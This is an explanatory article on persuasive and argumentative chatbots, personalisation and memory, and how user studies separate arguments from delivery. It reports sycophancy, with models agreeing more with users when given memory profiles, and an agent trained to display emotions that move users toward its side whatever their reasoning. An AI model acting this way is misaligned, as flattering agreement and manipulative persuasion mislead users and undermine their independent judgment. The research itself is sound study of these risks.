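# Chatbots that adapt to a user's style: their effect on opinions and how studies test for manipulation

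## Chatbots that argue, and what they can adapt to a user

An argumentative dialogue system is a chatbot that discusses arguments for and against a claim, to inform or persuade the user. Researchers build such systems for questions on which people disagree, such as whether marriage is outdated. People now ask similar questions of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which argue fluently although their makers did not design them for debate.

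Both sorts of chatbot can adapt their answers to the user. They can vary the length, sound brisk or warm, and start with the reason most likely to matter to that person. Developers add these features mostly for convenience, but on disputed questions these adjustments may steer what a user concludes even when every argument is sound.

### Systems that inform and systems that persuade

Most research on machine argument has treated argument as a contest. IBM's Project Debater, for instance, debates human opponents. *Opinion building based on the argumentative dialogue system BEA* (Aicher, Rach and colleagues, 2021) describes a cooperative system from Ulm University in Germany that argues for neither side. BEA, short for "Building Engaging Argumentation", is meant to lay out the pros and cons of a topic so that the user can reach a balanced opinion (Abro, Rach and colleagues, 2021, *Natural Language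 Understanding for Argumentative Dialogue Systems in the Opinion Building Domain*).

BEA takes its arguments from an argument graph, a stored network of statements that support or attack other statements. The version that Aicher, Weber and colleagues (2024) describe in *BEA* holds 72 arguments, taken from an online debating database, on the claim "Marriage is an outdated institution". The graph is a tree with that claim at the root, and each statement below it supports or attacks exactly one other. The user types freely, and a classifier maps the sentence to one of a few moves, such as asking for a reason for or against a claim, or going back up a level. The system then picks at random among the stored arguments that fit. It replies with the stored sentence, which the researchers edited by hand so that it stands alone, and sometimes adds a stock phrase that links it to what came before.

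In a sample dialogue, a user asks for an argument in favour and reads that marriage offers children no more stability than an ordinary monogamous relationship. The user clicks "Agree" and asks for more. BEA then proposes a look at the opposite view and, once the user accepts, presents the counterargument that marriage makes a relationship less casual and so gives a child a steadier home. A formula triggers this proposal. BEA estimates the user's stance *e* on a scale from 0 (against the claim) to 1 (in favour), and tracks the balance *F* of the arguments heard, from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). It combines them into a score for "reflective engagement":

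RUE = 1 − | *e* − (1 − (*F* + 1)/2) |

A user wholly in favour scores 0 after hearing only supporting arguments and 1 after hearing only opposing ones. When a user asks for a supporting argument, BEA calculates how each available argument would change the score. If the best opposing argument would leave the score higher than the best supporting one, BEA offers the opposing one, which the user can refuse. BEA's designers took no side on marriage, but the formula nudges users to form opinions in the way the designers think people should.

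A system built to persuade can use much the same kind of graph. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a graph with 1,288 nodes and an average of three counterarguments to each. Persuasion systems differ in how they choose arguments from the graph. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (2018) defines an automated persuasion system as one that presents arguments with a high chance of influencing the particular user. Its example is a system that encourages people to book regular dental check-ups. The system has a domain model, which contains the arguments it can present and those the user may have in mind, and a user model, which contains its assumptions about that person. Long exchanges of argument make people less likely to change their minds, so a system that presents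 every argument it has may persuade less effectively than one that picks a few.

General chatbots have no such graph. The large language models behind them learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and they produce reasons and wording together. A researcher can rewrite BEA's stock phrases without changing its 72 arguments, but asking ChatGPT for a friendlier tone may change its reasons as well. A general chatbot also has no fixed purpose in an argument, since whoever writes its instructions can ask for a balanced survey or a one-sided case. Even without such instructions, it may sway people through embedded political bias and excessive agreeableness, often without their noticing, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design. The same paper reports that chatbots debating political issues have often swayed opinions more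 than professional human debaters who had an incentive to do well.

### Four things a chatbot can adapt

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should make its buses free. A short answer might be, "Probably yes. Free fares get more people onto the buses." A longer one might be, "Probably yes. Free fares get more people onto the buses, they help poorer households most, and boarding is quicker when nobody has to pay. But the city loses the fare income and must raise taxes or cut services, and some of the new passengers would otherwise have walked." Both answers give the same verdict in the same plain tone.

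The two answers differ in how much the chatbot says. Researchers use the term elaborateness for how much information a system gives in a turn beyond the minimum needed to answer. Commercial chatbots let users set something close to it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offers a "Concise" style for shorter, more direct replies and an "Explanatory" style for people learning a new subject. Models also adjust length without being asked. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it said that the new one "matches the scale of the task", according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

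A chatbot can change its tone and wording while giving the same reasons. It could argue for free buses cheerfully or drily, in short words or in the language of transport economics. It could also imitate the way the user writes, which is called style matching. ChatGPT's settings include menus for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains with sample answers. Argumentative systems with a virtual body can also vary the emotion they display. *Towards Flexible Argumentation with Conversational Agents* (Rach, 2021) describes an on-screen agent that presents arguments with angry, happy or sad expressions. The user marks each statement as convincing, neutral or not convincing, and the agent learns its strategy from these marks.

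A chatbot can also keep the same length and tone but change its arguments to suit the user. It might tell a shopkeeper that free buses bring customers into the centre, and a parent that teenagers could get home without a lift. Both points may be sound, yet the two users form different impressions of the policy. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) develops this kind of selection for persuasive systems, which choose arguments by modelling the user's beliefs and concerns. BEA also selects arguments, but it favours points the user has so far neglected.

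Lastly, a chatbot can adapt its conclusion to the user. It might answer the same question "probably yes" for a user whose earlier chats praise public services and "probably not" for one who has complained about taxes. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of chatbot memory, singles out cases where stored beliefs about a user wrongly influence an answer that should be neutral and factual.

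Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for such shifts using real conversations. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each, and then generated new answers with and without that history. Given a memory profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to agree with the user in personal advice, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that memory does not have to make a model more agreeable. The students also rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their views. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only where the model could infer them, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

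Personalisation, which means using information about a user to choose what a chatbot says or how it says it, can affect a chatbot's tone and its position differently. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles, with details such as age, education and personality. The profiles generally made the models more validating and more deferential, but their effect on the models' positions depended on the role. As advisers on personal problems, the models challenged the user's framing more often, while as debate partners they became more open to the user's view. Another language model scored the responses, with no human readers involved, so the study shows how chatbots write for different people but not what those people would go on to believe.

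### Arguments or delivery

Content means the claims, reasons and evidence a user receives, including which arguments the chatbot chooses and which side it takes. Presentation means the wording, tone, voice and stated source of that content. Length counts as presentation only when the content stays the same.

The two answers about buses show why. The terse one gives a single reason, in favour, while the long one gives three in favour and two against. Someone who reads only the terse answer saves a few seconds but doesn't learn that the city would lose its fare income. A chatbot could have made the answer longer without adding a reason, by saying that this is a fine question and that many cities are wrestling with it, which would have changed only the presentation. In ordinary use, however, a shorter answer usually leaves reasons out. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of how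 researchers judge such systems, notes that the length of a reply determines how much information one turn can carry, and that short replies may frustrate a user while long ones may lose the user's attention.

Commercial products also blur the line between style and content. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's selectable "personalities" only guide how it communicates, and illustrates them with answers to the question of whether ants farm fungi. The default answer explains that the ants weed out competing fungi, regulate humidity and protect the crop from pests. The "Efficient" answer omits all of this but adds that the ants grow their fungus in underground chambers. OpenAI also says the less warm setting keeps "the same response length and completeness", but in its sample answers on preparing for a job interview, only the cooler version mentions researching the company and confirming logistics.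 These short illustrations on a help page don't measure how ChatGPT behaves in general, but they show how easily a change in style can also change the content.

Suppose people who read the long answer about buses end up more favourable to free fares than people who read the terse one. The additional reasons may have convinced them. Or the answer's length and fluency may have made the chatbot seem well informed, in which case an equally long and fluent answer with weaker reasons would have worked just as well. Asking people for their opinion before and after the conversation cannot show whether the arguments or their delivery changed people's minds, because the two answers differ in both.

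The difference matters because users can check a reason. A reader who doubts that free fares speed up boarding can look for figures from a city that has tried them. A confident or friendly tone gives them nothing similar to check, and it can accompany a bad argument as easily as a good one. Presentation is not suspect in itself, since clear wording helps people follow a sound argument. Content can also mislead, even when it is accurate. A chatbot that gave only the three reasons for free buses would say nothing false but would leave its user badly informed.

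Persuasion, broadly defined, is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

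### Chatbots that remember their users

A few years ago, chatbots that tailored their arguments to a person were mainly laboratory systems. Large commercial chatbots now have the means to do this as standard. ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, has had a memory since April 2024. At first this was a list of facts that it mostly saved when a user asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the replacement, a background process that draws on many past conversations to build and revise a picture of each user. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts. In January 2026, Google began offering a comparable feature that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user switches it on (Woodward, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, 2026).

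Memory changes what a chatbot says as well as how it says it, and OpenAI advertises the feature for this reason. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights and food halls. With memory, it builds the trip around wildlife photography and steers the user away from crowded seating. This is useful for a holiday, but on a disputed political question, the considerations that a user would skip may be the ones worth hearing.

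A chatbot's manner can also change when it remembers the user. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, compared replies with and without memory and found more language of deference and agreement in those with memory. Its prompt also told the models to act as the user's friend, so the test may overstate what an ordinary user would see.

Companies have set some limits. Claude's memory is on by default for all accounts, including free ones, but according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* (2026), it does not save a user's politics or religious beliefs unless the user opts in. ChatGPT can list sources beneath a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. A user who asks about free buses may therefore be unable to tell which remembered details affected the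 answer, or what reasons another user would have been given.

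## How a system decides how much to say

A system that adapts how much it says needs more material than it will use and an estimate of how much each user wants. Outsiders can inspect both in an argumentative dialogue system, because it stores the material in an argument graph and calculates the estimates with published formulas. General chatbots make similar choices without an argument graph or published formulas.

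### Moving through the graph

BEA, the Ulm system that discusses whether marriage is outdated, presents one argument at a time, and the user chooses which part of the graph to open next. *Towards Building a Spoken Dialogue System for Argument Exploration* (Aicher, Gerstenlauer and colleagues, 2022) lists the available moves. The user can ask for reasons, go back up a level, return to an argument skipped earlier or ask how many arguments remain. They can also prefer an argument, reject it or express indifference, and can ask BEA for its estimate of their overall stance.

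In an earlier version, users heard all the arguments on a point before giving an opinion. The researchers dropped this because people find long stretches of synthetic speech hard to follow. How much users hear now depends on how often they ask. Twenty people tried the new version and could stop once they had used every move. Of the 71 arguments below the main claim, they heard about 19 on average when they spoke to BEA and 14 when they used a menu.

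BEA estimates the user's stance from these judgements. Every argument has a weight *ω*, which starts at 0.01. Its strength *s* also depends on the arguments directly below it. If *E* is the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, then

*s* = 1 − (1 − *ω*²) / (1 + *ω* · exp(*E*))

An argument with no supporters or attackers has a strength equal to its weight. If its weight is 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.5 raises its strength to 0.59, and one attacker of strength 0.5 lowers it to 0.42.

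Rejecting an argument sets its strength to 0. Preferring it raises the strength by an amount that depends on how many of its siblings (the other arguments attached to the same statement) the user has heard:

*s*′ = *s*max + (heard / available) · (1 − *s*max)

Here *s*max is the strength of the strongest sibling, or 0.5 if the user has not yet preferred any. Suppose a claim has four arguments below it. A user who prefers the first one straight away gives it a strength of 0.5 + ¼ · 0.5 = 0.625. A user who hears all four and then picks a favourite gives it a strength of 1, because a choice made with more knowledge of the alternatives counts as stronger evidence of what the user thinks.

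BEA then recalculates the strengths up to the root of the tree. If the claims in favour of the main claim are stronger in total than those against it, BEA classifies the user as supporting the main claim. The calculation leaves out arguments the user has not heard. This is sensible, since people have no opinion on arguments they have never heard, but it makes the estimated stance depend on which arguments came up.

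### Elaborateness and indirectness

The idea of adjusting how much a system says comes from research on spoken assistants, which mostly dealt with uncontroversial matters such as the weather or health care. In *Exploring the Applicability of Elaborateness and Indirectness in Dialogue Management*, Pragst, Minker and Ultes distinguish two ways of adapting to a user. If a system detects that a user is angry, asking what is wrong is a "hard" adaptation, while giving its intended reply more politely is a "soft" one. By their definition, soft adaptation keeps the content of a statement and changes only how the system presents it. They recommend it partly because it is "less obvious to the user". This makes conversation smoother in an assistant for carers, but on a disputed question, users cannot allow for an adjustment they do not notice.

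Two proposed soft adaptations are elaborateness and indirectness. If a user asks for the current weather, an elaborate system might add the forecast for the next few days. Indirectness is about how concretely the system states information. A direct system says that it is raining, while an indirect one advises taking an umbrella and lets the user infer the rain.

Elaborateness fits the definition of soft adaptation badly, since adding tomorrow's forecast to today's weather changes the content, not just the presentation. The experiment came closer to the definition than the weather example did. The researchers filmed an actor playing a caregiver who asks a virtual adviser named Christian how to get an elderly man to drink more. In both versions, Christian suggests sweetened tea, company at the table, food with a lot of fluid, and a more colourful glass. In the elaborate and indirect version,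 he brings up these ideas one by one and adds remarks, such as that the man will be happy whenever he sees his granddaughter's cup. In the concise and direct version, he announces three more ideas and goes through them.

The 270 participants each watched both versions. When the caregiver seemed involved in the conversation, viewers found Christian more spontaneous, responsive and emotionally involved in the elaborate, indirect version, and said they would rather take part in that conversation. When the caregiver seemed distracted, these differences were no longer significant. The advice was nearly the same in both versions, so the results mostly concern presentation. However, the scripts varied elaborateness and indirectness together, so we can't tell which mattered. The viewers also rated someone else's conversation, and nobody asked them whether they believed the advice.

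In a later study, *What Causes the Differences in Communication Styles?*, Miehle, Minker and Ultes asked 339 people from Germany, Poland, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom to read conversations with a digital agent. At each turn, participants chose among four replies, one for each combination of direct or indirect and elaborate or concise. They picked an elaborate reply 73% of the time and a direct one 67% of the time. The preference for elaborate replies ranged from 68% among Germans to 82% among Spaniards. It also varied with the agent's role, from 66% when the agent acted as a personal assistant to 86% when it acted as an expert on bathing a baby. People may therefore want the most detail from a chatbot when they treat it as an authority, though participants compared four replies side by side, while a user sees only one.

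The replies in this study also show how shortening can alter a claim. Asked about the weather, the concise and direct agent answers, "It will rain." The elaborate and direct version is "It will be cloudy mostly and it might rain during the afternoon." The short reply omits the timing and turns a possibility into a certainty. On the question of free buses, the same kind of cut could turn "may reduce traffic in some cities" into "reduces traffic", which changes the claim while appearing to change only the style.

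A system also needs extra content to give an elaborate reply. Researchers wrote all the replies in these studies by hand, which is impractical for a system that must handle many topics. *Acquisition and Assessment of Semantic Content for the Generation of Elaborateness* (Pragst, Yoshino and colleagues, 2017) addresses how to obtain this content.

### Following the user's own style

People in conversation tend to converge in their wording and timing. A spoken system can do the same only if it recognises the user's style during the conversation. Miehle, Feustel and colleagues (2020) built a classifier to do this in *Estimating User Communication Styles for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They used 135 German conversations about health care in which one person played the system and another the user. Three raters scored each of 4,887 dialogue acts, which are units of speech with a single function such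 as a greeting or a request, from 1 (extremely concise or direct) to 5 (extremely elaborate or indirect). The researchers merged the top three scores because raters found them hard to tell apart, then trained a small neural network to predict the resulting scores.

The network needed only the type of dialogue act and the number of words to classify elaborateness. Averaged over the three remaining classes, it correctly identified 84% of cases, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common class. Adding grammatical information made no difference. Indirectness was harder to classify, as it had been for the raters, who often disagreed about it. Even when the network only had to separate direct from indirect, it scored 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

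Raters judged elaborateness by how much additional information a person gave, yet a word count predicted their scores well. Longer turns probably do contain more information in conversations about health care. But a word count cannot distinguish a user who gives three reasons from one who gives a single reason at length, so a system that relies on it responds mainly to how talkative people are.

The next step is to choose the system's style. Miehle, Minker and Ultes (2022), in *When to Say What and How*, found that the system's style correlated significantly with the style the user had just shown in a multilingual set of conversations. They extended the usual design of a spoken system with one component that classifies the user's latest style and another that selects a style for the reply. Both are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and both did better than always predicting the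 most common style.

A network trained in this way learns which style usually comes next in its examples, not which style would leave the user best informed. If terse questions tend to get terse answers in the examples, the network will also answer tersely when people wrote briefly because they were on a phone or unsure of the language. This matters little for a weather report, but a person who types "free buses good?" may need the arguments as much as someone who writes a paragraph.

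*Towards modelling elaborateness in argumentative dialogue systems* (Aicher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) addresses elaborateness in systems that discuss arguments. Adding tomorrow's weather to today's favours no side, but most of what a system could add from an argument graph is another argument, and every argument supports or attacks something. A system that becomes more elaborate must therefore also choose which branch to draw on.

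### Estimating what interests the user

A system can decide how much to say by following the user's interest. It could ask about that interest directly, but such questions interrupt the discussion. *User Interest Modelling in Argumentative Dialogue Systems* (Aicher, Gerstenlauer and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a way to estimate interest from the course of the conversation.

To estimate users' interests, BEA's designers sorted its arguments into ten overlapping topics, including children, divorce, law and religion. The model scores a user's interest in a topic by how many of the available arguments they have requested, and gives credit for following a branch downwards. Someone who has asked for five of the ten arguments about children scores higher on that topic than someone who has asked for one. The model ignores time spent because arguments differ in length and users cannot know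 in advance how long the next one will be.

A neural network then predicts from these values whether the user is still interested in the current discussion. It was right 74.9% of the time. How good that is depends on how often users lose interest. If they stayed interested in three quarters of the turns, a program that always predicted interest would do equally well. When BEA detects a loss of interest, it picks a new claim. The researchers also tried to train networks to make this choice, but none gave reliable results, so they wrote a rule that favours claims the user hasn't heard on the topics with the highest interest scores. If several claims remain, the rule favours the topics on which the user has preferred the most arguments and rejected the fewest.

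A user's requests are a rough sign of interest but a poor sign of agreement. A user might ask for argument after argument about divorce because the topic is close to home, or because they find the case weak and hope for something better. Either way, the system offers more about divorce. Most topics can contain arguments on both sides, so following the user's interest need not favour one side of the debate, though it does narrow the discussion. The rule's final step can favour one side, because it steers towards topics where the user liked what they heard.

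### Learning a delivery that persuades

An agent can use the same kind of feedback to persuade. *Predicting persuasive effectiveness for multimodal behavior adaptation using bipolar weighted argument graphs* (Weber, Janowski and colleagues, 2020) describes an on-screen agent that uses arguments from hotel reviews to convince users that a hotel is, or is not, worth a visit. The researchers chose hotels because people rarely have an opinion about one they don't know, which made it easier to study the agent's manner. At each step the agent picks an argument at random from those connected to what it has already said, including arguments against its own side. It adapts only which emotion it displays and how strongly.

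As with the on-screen agent that Rach describes, the user marks each argument, and the system records "convincing" as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "not convincing" as 0. It combines these ratings into a value *v* for every statement in the graph:

*v* = (own rating + sum of supporters' *v* + sum of attackers' (1 − *v*)) / (1 + number of arguments directly below)

The system gives a neutral rating of 0.5 to the main claim and to any argument the agent has not yet presented. If the main claim has one supporting argument and one attacking argument, *v* is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 before the conversation. If the user finds the supporting argument convincing, *v* rises to (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67. If the user then finds the attacking argument convincing too, *v* falls back to 0.5. The system predicts that the user favours the main claim if *v* is at least 0.5, and the confidence of the prediction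 is higher the further *v* is from 0.5.

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out actions and repeats those that bring a reward. The reward is the change in *v*, measured in the direction of the agent's assigned side. The agent chooses an emotion to display with each argument based on which side the argument favours, whether it supports or attacks the previous statement, and how positive or negative its wording is. It usually displays the emotion that has worked best in similar cases, but one time in twenty it picks one at random. If a user responds well to bad news delivered sadly, the agent will deliver more bad news sadly. The reward depends only on whether the user moves towards the agent's side, not on whether the emotion helped the user weigh the argument or distracted them from it.

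The researchers tested this learning on 1,000 simulated users. Each had a built-in preference for certain emotions, and the agent gradually found it, even when a quarter of the feedback was random. The simulation shows that the method can find such preferences where they exist, but it cannot show that real people have them or that catering to them changes anyone's mind.

The test with people covered only the prediction of stance. Forty-eight students each heard and rated 43 arguments over 10 to 15 minutes, and then said whether they would like to visit the hotel. The share of ratings in favour of the agent's side had a correlation of 0.92 with the final value of *v* (1 would be perfect), as expected, because the system calculates *v* from those ratings. The comparison with the students' decisions is more informative. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 55%, the system was right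 63.3% of the time. With 48 people, that must be 19 out of 30, with the other 18 below the threshold, and random guessing at 50% would do at least that well about one time in ten. At a confidence of 90% or more, the system was right 87.5% of the time, or for seven people out of eight.

Weber and colleagues also suggest that the system could stop once the predicted stance shows that a user is probably convinced. A conversation would then end when the user agreed, whether or not they had heard the best arguments on the other side. Users who were easier to convince could receive much less information than others.

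### How language models make the same choices

A language model writes its answer piece by piece and stops when it produces a signal that the answer is finished. The answer's length and the reasons it includes both depend on the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece. No part of the model counts the arguments or lists those it has left out. Developers and users can influence the probabilities before the answer begins.

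The simplest way to control how much a chatbot says is to instruct it. A developer can add text before every conversation telling the model, for example, to keep answers under a hundred words, and a user can choose a concise style in the settings. An instruction to be brief doesn't specify which reasons to keep, so a model asked about free buses may give two points for each side, or just its verdict and the most familiar reason for it. The chatbot's developers have to ask the question many times to see which reasons it tends to give, whereas BEA's designers can state exactly how their system picks the next argument.

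Memory works similarly. Software selects stored details that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. The note "prefers short answers" may shorten a reply, while "runs a small shop in the centre" may lead the model to raise the argument about customers. These notes serve the same purpose as BEA's interest scores and the user model in a persuasion system, but they are ordinary sentences, and no formula connects a note to its effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing answers with and without the note, as Jain and colleagues did with students' chat histories.

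Preference training happens before users talk to the chatbot. People, or another model acting as a judge, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a scoring model, then adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning so that its answers get higher scores. The hotel agent also learned from approval, but it could change only its emotions, and it learned about one person at a time. Preference training uses the preferences of many judges and can change everything about an answer, including its length, tone, reasons and verdict.

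The judges do not report how far an answer changed their opinion, so this training does not directly reward persuasion. But a judge may prefer the longer of two answers for its additional reasons or only because it seems thorough, and the recorded choice is the same. If judges share the preference for elaborate replies that Miehle, Minker and Ultes found in five countries, the training will reward length, even when it adds no reasons. It will also reward agreement if judges prefer answers that match their views. The training produces a general tendency, which instructions and memories then adjust for each user.

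### When shortening becomes lopsided

Suppose there are four arguments for a claim and four against it, all true and all equally strong. The balance of what a user hears can be defined as

balance = (pro − con) / (pro + con)

where "pro" and "con" are the numbers of arguments heard on each side. The balance is 0 when the sides are equal, 1 when the user has heard only supporting arguments, and −1 when they have heard only opposing ones.

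One system shortens both sides equally. It gives two arguments for and two against to a user who likes brief answers, and all eight, four on each side, to a user who likes long ones. The brief version leaves out half the arguments, but the balance is 0 in both cases because each side gets the same number.

Another system starts with one argument on each side and expands only the branches the user asks about. A user inclined to accept the claim asks three times for more reasons in favour and ends up with four for and one against, a balance of (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. A user with the opposite inclination asks three times for reasons against and ends up with a balance of −0.6.

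| What the user hears | For | Against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both sides shortened equally | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| More on request, user asks about reasons for | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| More on request, user asks about reasons against | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |

One user could reasonably conclude that the claim has strong support, and the other that it faces strong objections, although the full set of arguments favours neither side. This could happen even though the system told them nothing false and refused none of their requests. It also gave each of them five arguments, one more than it gave the user who received the short balanced answer.

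The system's own estimates can then reinforce the difference. Suppose the first user finds all five arguments equally convincing. BEA's method, which ignores unheard arguments, adds four supporting arguments and subtracts one opposing argument, each of strength *s*. The result is a stance of 4*s* − *s* = 3*s*, so the user appears to support the claim. The hotel agent's formula counts the three unheard arguments as neutral and gives (0.5 + 4 + 0 + 1.5) / 9 = 0.67, which leads to the same prediction. If this user had heard two arguments on each side and found all of them convincing, both methods would have put them exactly in the middle. A system that uses the estimate to decide what to say next would therefore be responding to apparent support that its own earlier choice of arguments had produced.

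Equal shortening cannot keep an answer balanced when there is room for only one argument, because the balance is then always 1 or −1. In the earlier example on free buses, the terse reply gave one reason in favour, for a balance of 1, while the longer reply gave three reasons for and two against, for a balance of 0.2. Equal numbers of arguments can also mislead when the arguments differ in strength, since two weak objections do not offset two strong reasons in favour.

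One defence of a system that expands on request is that users choose what to hear, which has some force when they can see what they are missing. BEA shows a progress bar with the number of arguments still unheard, and a user who asks for a fourth supporting argument knows that they have not asked for a second opposing one. The defence is weaker when a system infers from past behaviour what the user would like to hear and expands on it unasked, because the user has made no choice and is not shown what the system left out.

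BEA's score for reflective engagement can show the problem early. Suppose an undecided user, with a stance *e* of 0.5, has heard two arguments for and one against, and asks for another in favour. If BEA's balance *F* works like the one above, a further argument in favour would raise it to 0.5 and give a score of 1 − | 0.5 − (1 − 1.5/2) | = 0.75. An opposing argument would score higher, at 1, because it would bring the balance to 0. Weber and Aicher (2023) tested a model with an intervention mechanism on 58 people and reported a significant effect on how much participants reflected. A language model could follow an instruction to give both sides equal space, but without a fixed list of arguments it has no total to check the result against.

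## How a user study separates arguments from presentation

A user study can easily show that people's opinions changed after they talked to a chatbot. To find out why, researchers have to compare versions of the conversation that differ in only one respect. The conclusions they can draw depend on what the versions had in common and how many people took part.

### Ratings before and after a conversation

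Most studies measure each participant's opinion twice. Suppose participants rate their support for free buses from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues in favour, and then rate it again. If the average rises from 55 to 61, the chatbot may have caused the 6-point increase. But participants may also have changed their own minds while thinking about buses for ten minutes, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Ratings also shift because of regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, whatever happens in between.

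Regression to the mean is a particular danger when researchers select participants by their first rating. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, and kept only people who rated their belief in a theory at 50 or more out of 100. Some of them had probably rated it higher than they would have on another day. To measure how far ratings would fall without any counterargument, the researchers assigned some participants at random to chat about an unrelated topic. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by only 1.4 points among these 203 people, compared with 14.6 points among the 336 whose chatbot argued against it.

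The effect of the conversation is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (after − before) with the chatbot − (after − before) in the control group

If support for free buses rose by 6 points among people who talked to the chatbot and by 4 points in the control group, the chatbot's effect was 2 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so researchers can also compare the final ratings directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared final ratings among almost 77,000 people in the UK and used the first ratings only to make the estimate more precise.

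The first rating can also distort the result. In the conspiracy experiments, participants usually explained their evidence before rating their belief, and explaining a belief may already expose its gaps. The statement they rated also tended to include that evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they had dropped one bad reason. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested both possibilities. Belief fell by 10.9 points with the usual procedure, 10.3 when people rated it before explaining, and 13.3 when the statement left out their evidence. These differences could be due to chance, so the measurement method probably did not create the effect.

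### What the control group does instead

In some studies, including the main comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group has no conversation. The measured effect then includes everything the conversation adds, from its arguments to the novelty of discussing politics with a machine. This comparison is right for testing whether the chatbot changes opinions, but it cannot show which part of the conversation changed them.

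Having a control group talk to a chatbot about another topic rules out some alternative explanations for a change in opinion. In *Just the Facts*, the control group talked to the same kind of chatbot about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Both groups talked to a fluent, responsive chatbot, so that experience alone cannot explain why the treatment group changed their minds more.

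A static text gives the control group information on the disputed topic without a conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the event. Of the two comparison groups, one chatted about cats and dogs and the other read a list of 15 checked facts with sources. The table shows how many points lower belief was after the chatbot's arguments than in each comparison group.

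| Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Compared with unrelated chat | Compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own theory, Trump | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| A cover-up or conspiracy, Trump | 7.0 | 3.2 (not significant) |
| Participant's own theory, Kirk | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| A cover-up or conspiracy, Kirk | 7.5 | 5.9 |

In the second row, whether the effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, depends on the choice of control group. The fact list and the conversation also differed in content as well as format. Everyone read the same 15 facts, while the chatbot could pick the points that answered each person's own reasons and add arguments that were not on the list. The chatbot's advantage over the list may therefore come entirely from better-chosen content rather than from the back-and-forth.

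To isolate the effect of the format, a study would have to give each person a text with the same arguments they would have heard in conversation. *Just the Facts* comes closer by having the AI write a single message for each participant. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation, but a single message has room for fewer arguments than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. But the conversations in their studies lasted nine minutes on average, so participants probably received much more material as well as a chance to reply.

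A chatbot also looks less effective when the text it is compared with is more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, compared a chatbot with one-sided information cards on politics, investment and health. The health cards, presented as reviews by a focus group, worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the chatbot looked least effective on health.

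### Changing one feature at a time

A study can isolate the effect of presentation by keeping the arguments the same and varying their delivery. A system with an argument graph suits this design because researchers can give two groups the same stored sentences, one with a happy face and the other with an angry one. With a language model, they have to prepare the text in advance. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, started from neutral answers and had a model rewrite each one with hedges, such as "I'm not sure", or with assertions, such as "Undoubtedly". The rewrites kept the facts and were meant to change only the tone.

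A hedged answer makes a weaker claim than a confident one. A reader who finds it less convincing may be reasoning well, because honest doubt is a reason for caution. In this design, researchers must vary confidence regardless of how reliable the answer is, so they can measure how people respond to a confident tone but not whether that response would serve them well in ordinary use.

Keeping the arguments fixed is even harder in live conversation, because a chatbot's replies depend on the user even when researchers keep its instructions the same. To test whether a friendly setting mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told some participants that they were about to debate the AI. But people who expect a debate may write more combative messages, and the chatbot will then respond with different arguments.

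The reverse design keeps the delivery the same and changes or removes the arguments, as the same researchers did when they told a chatbot to persuade people without facts. A chatbot replaces the missing arguments with something else, in their case more stories and metaphors. If the chatbot without facts persuades less, the facts must have mattered. That result wouldn't show that delivery was unimportant, because the same fluent and polite manner may have helped both chatbots.

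### Changing arguments and delivery together

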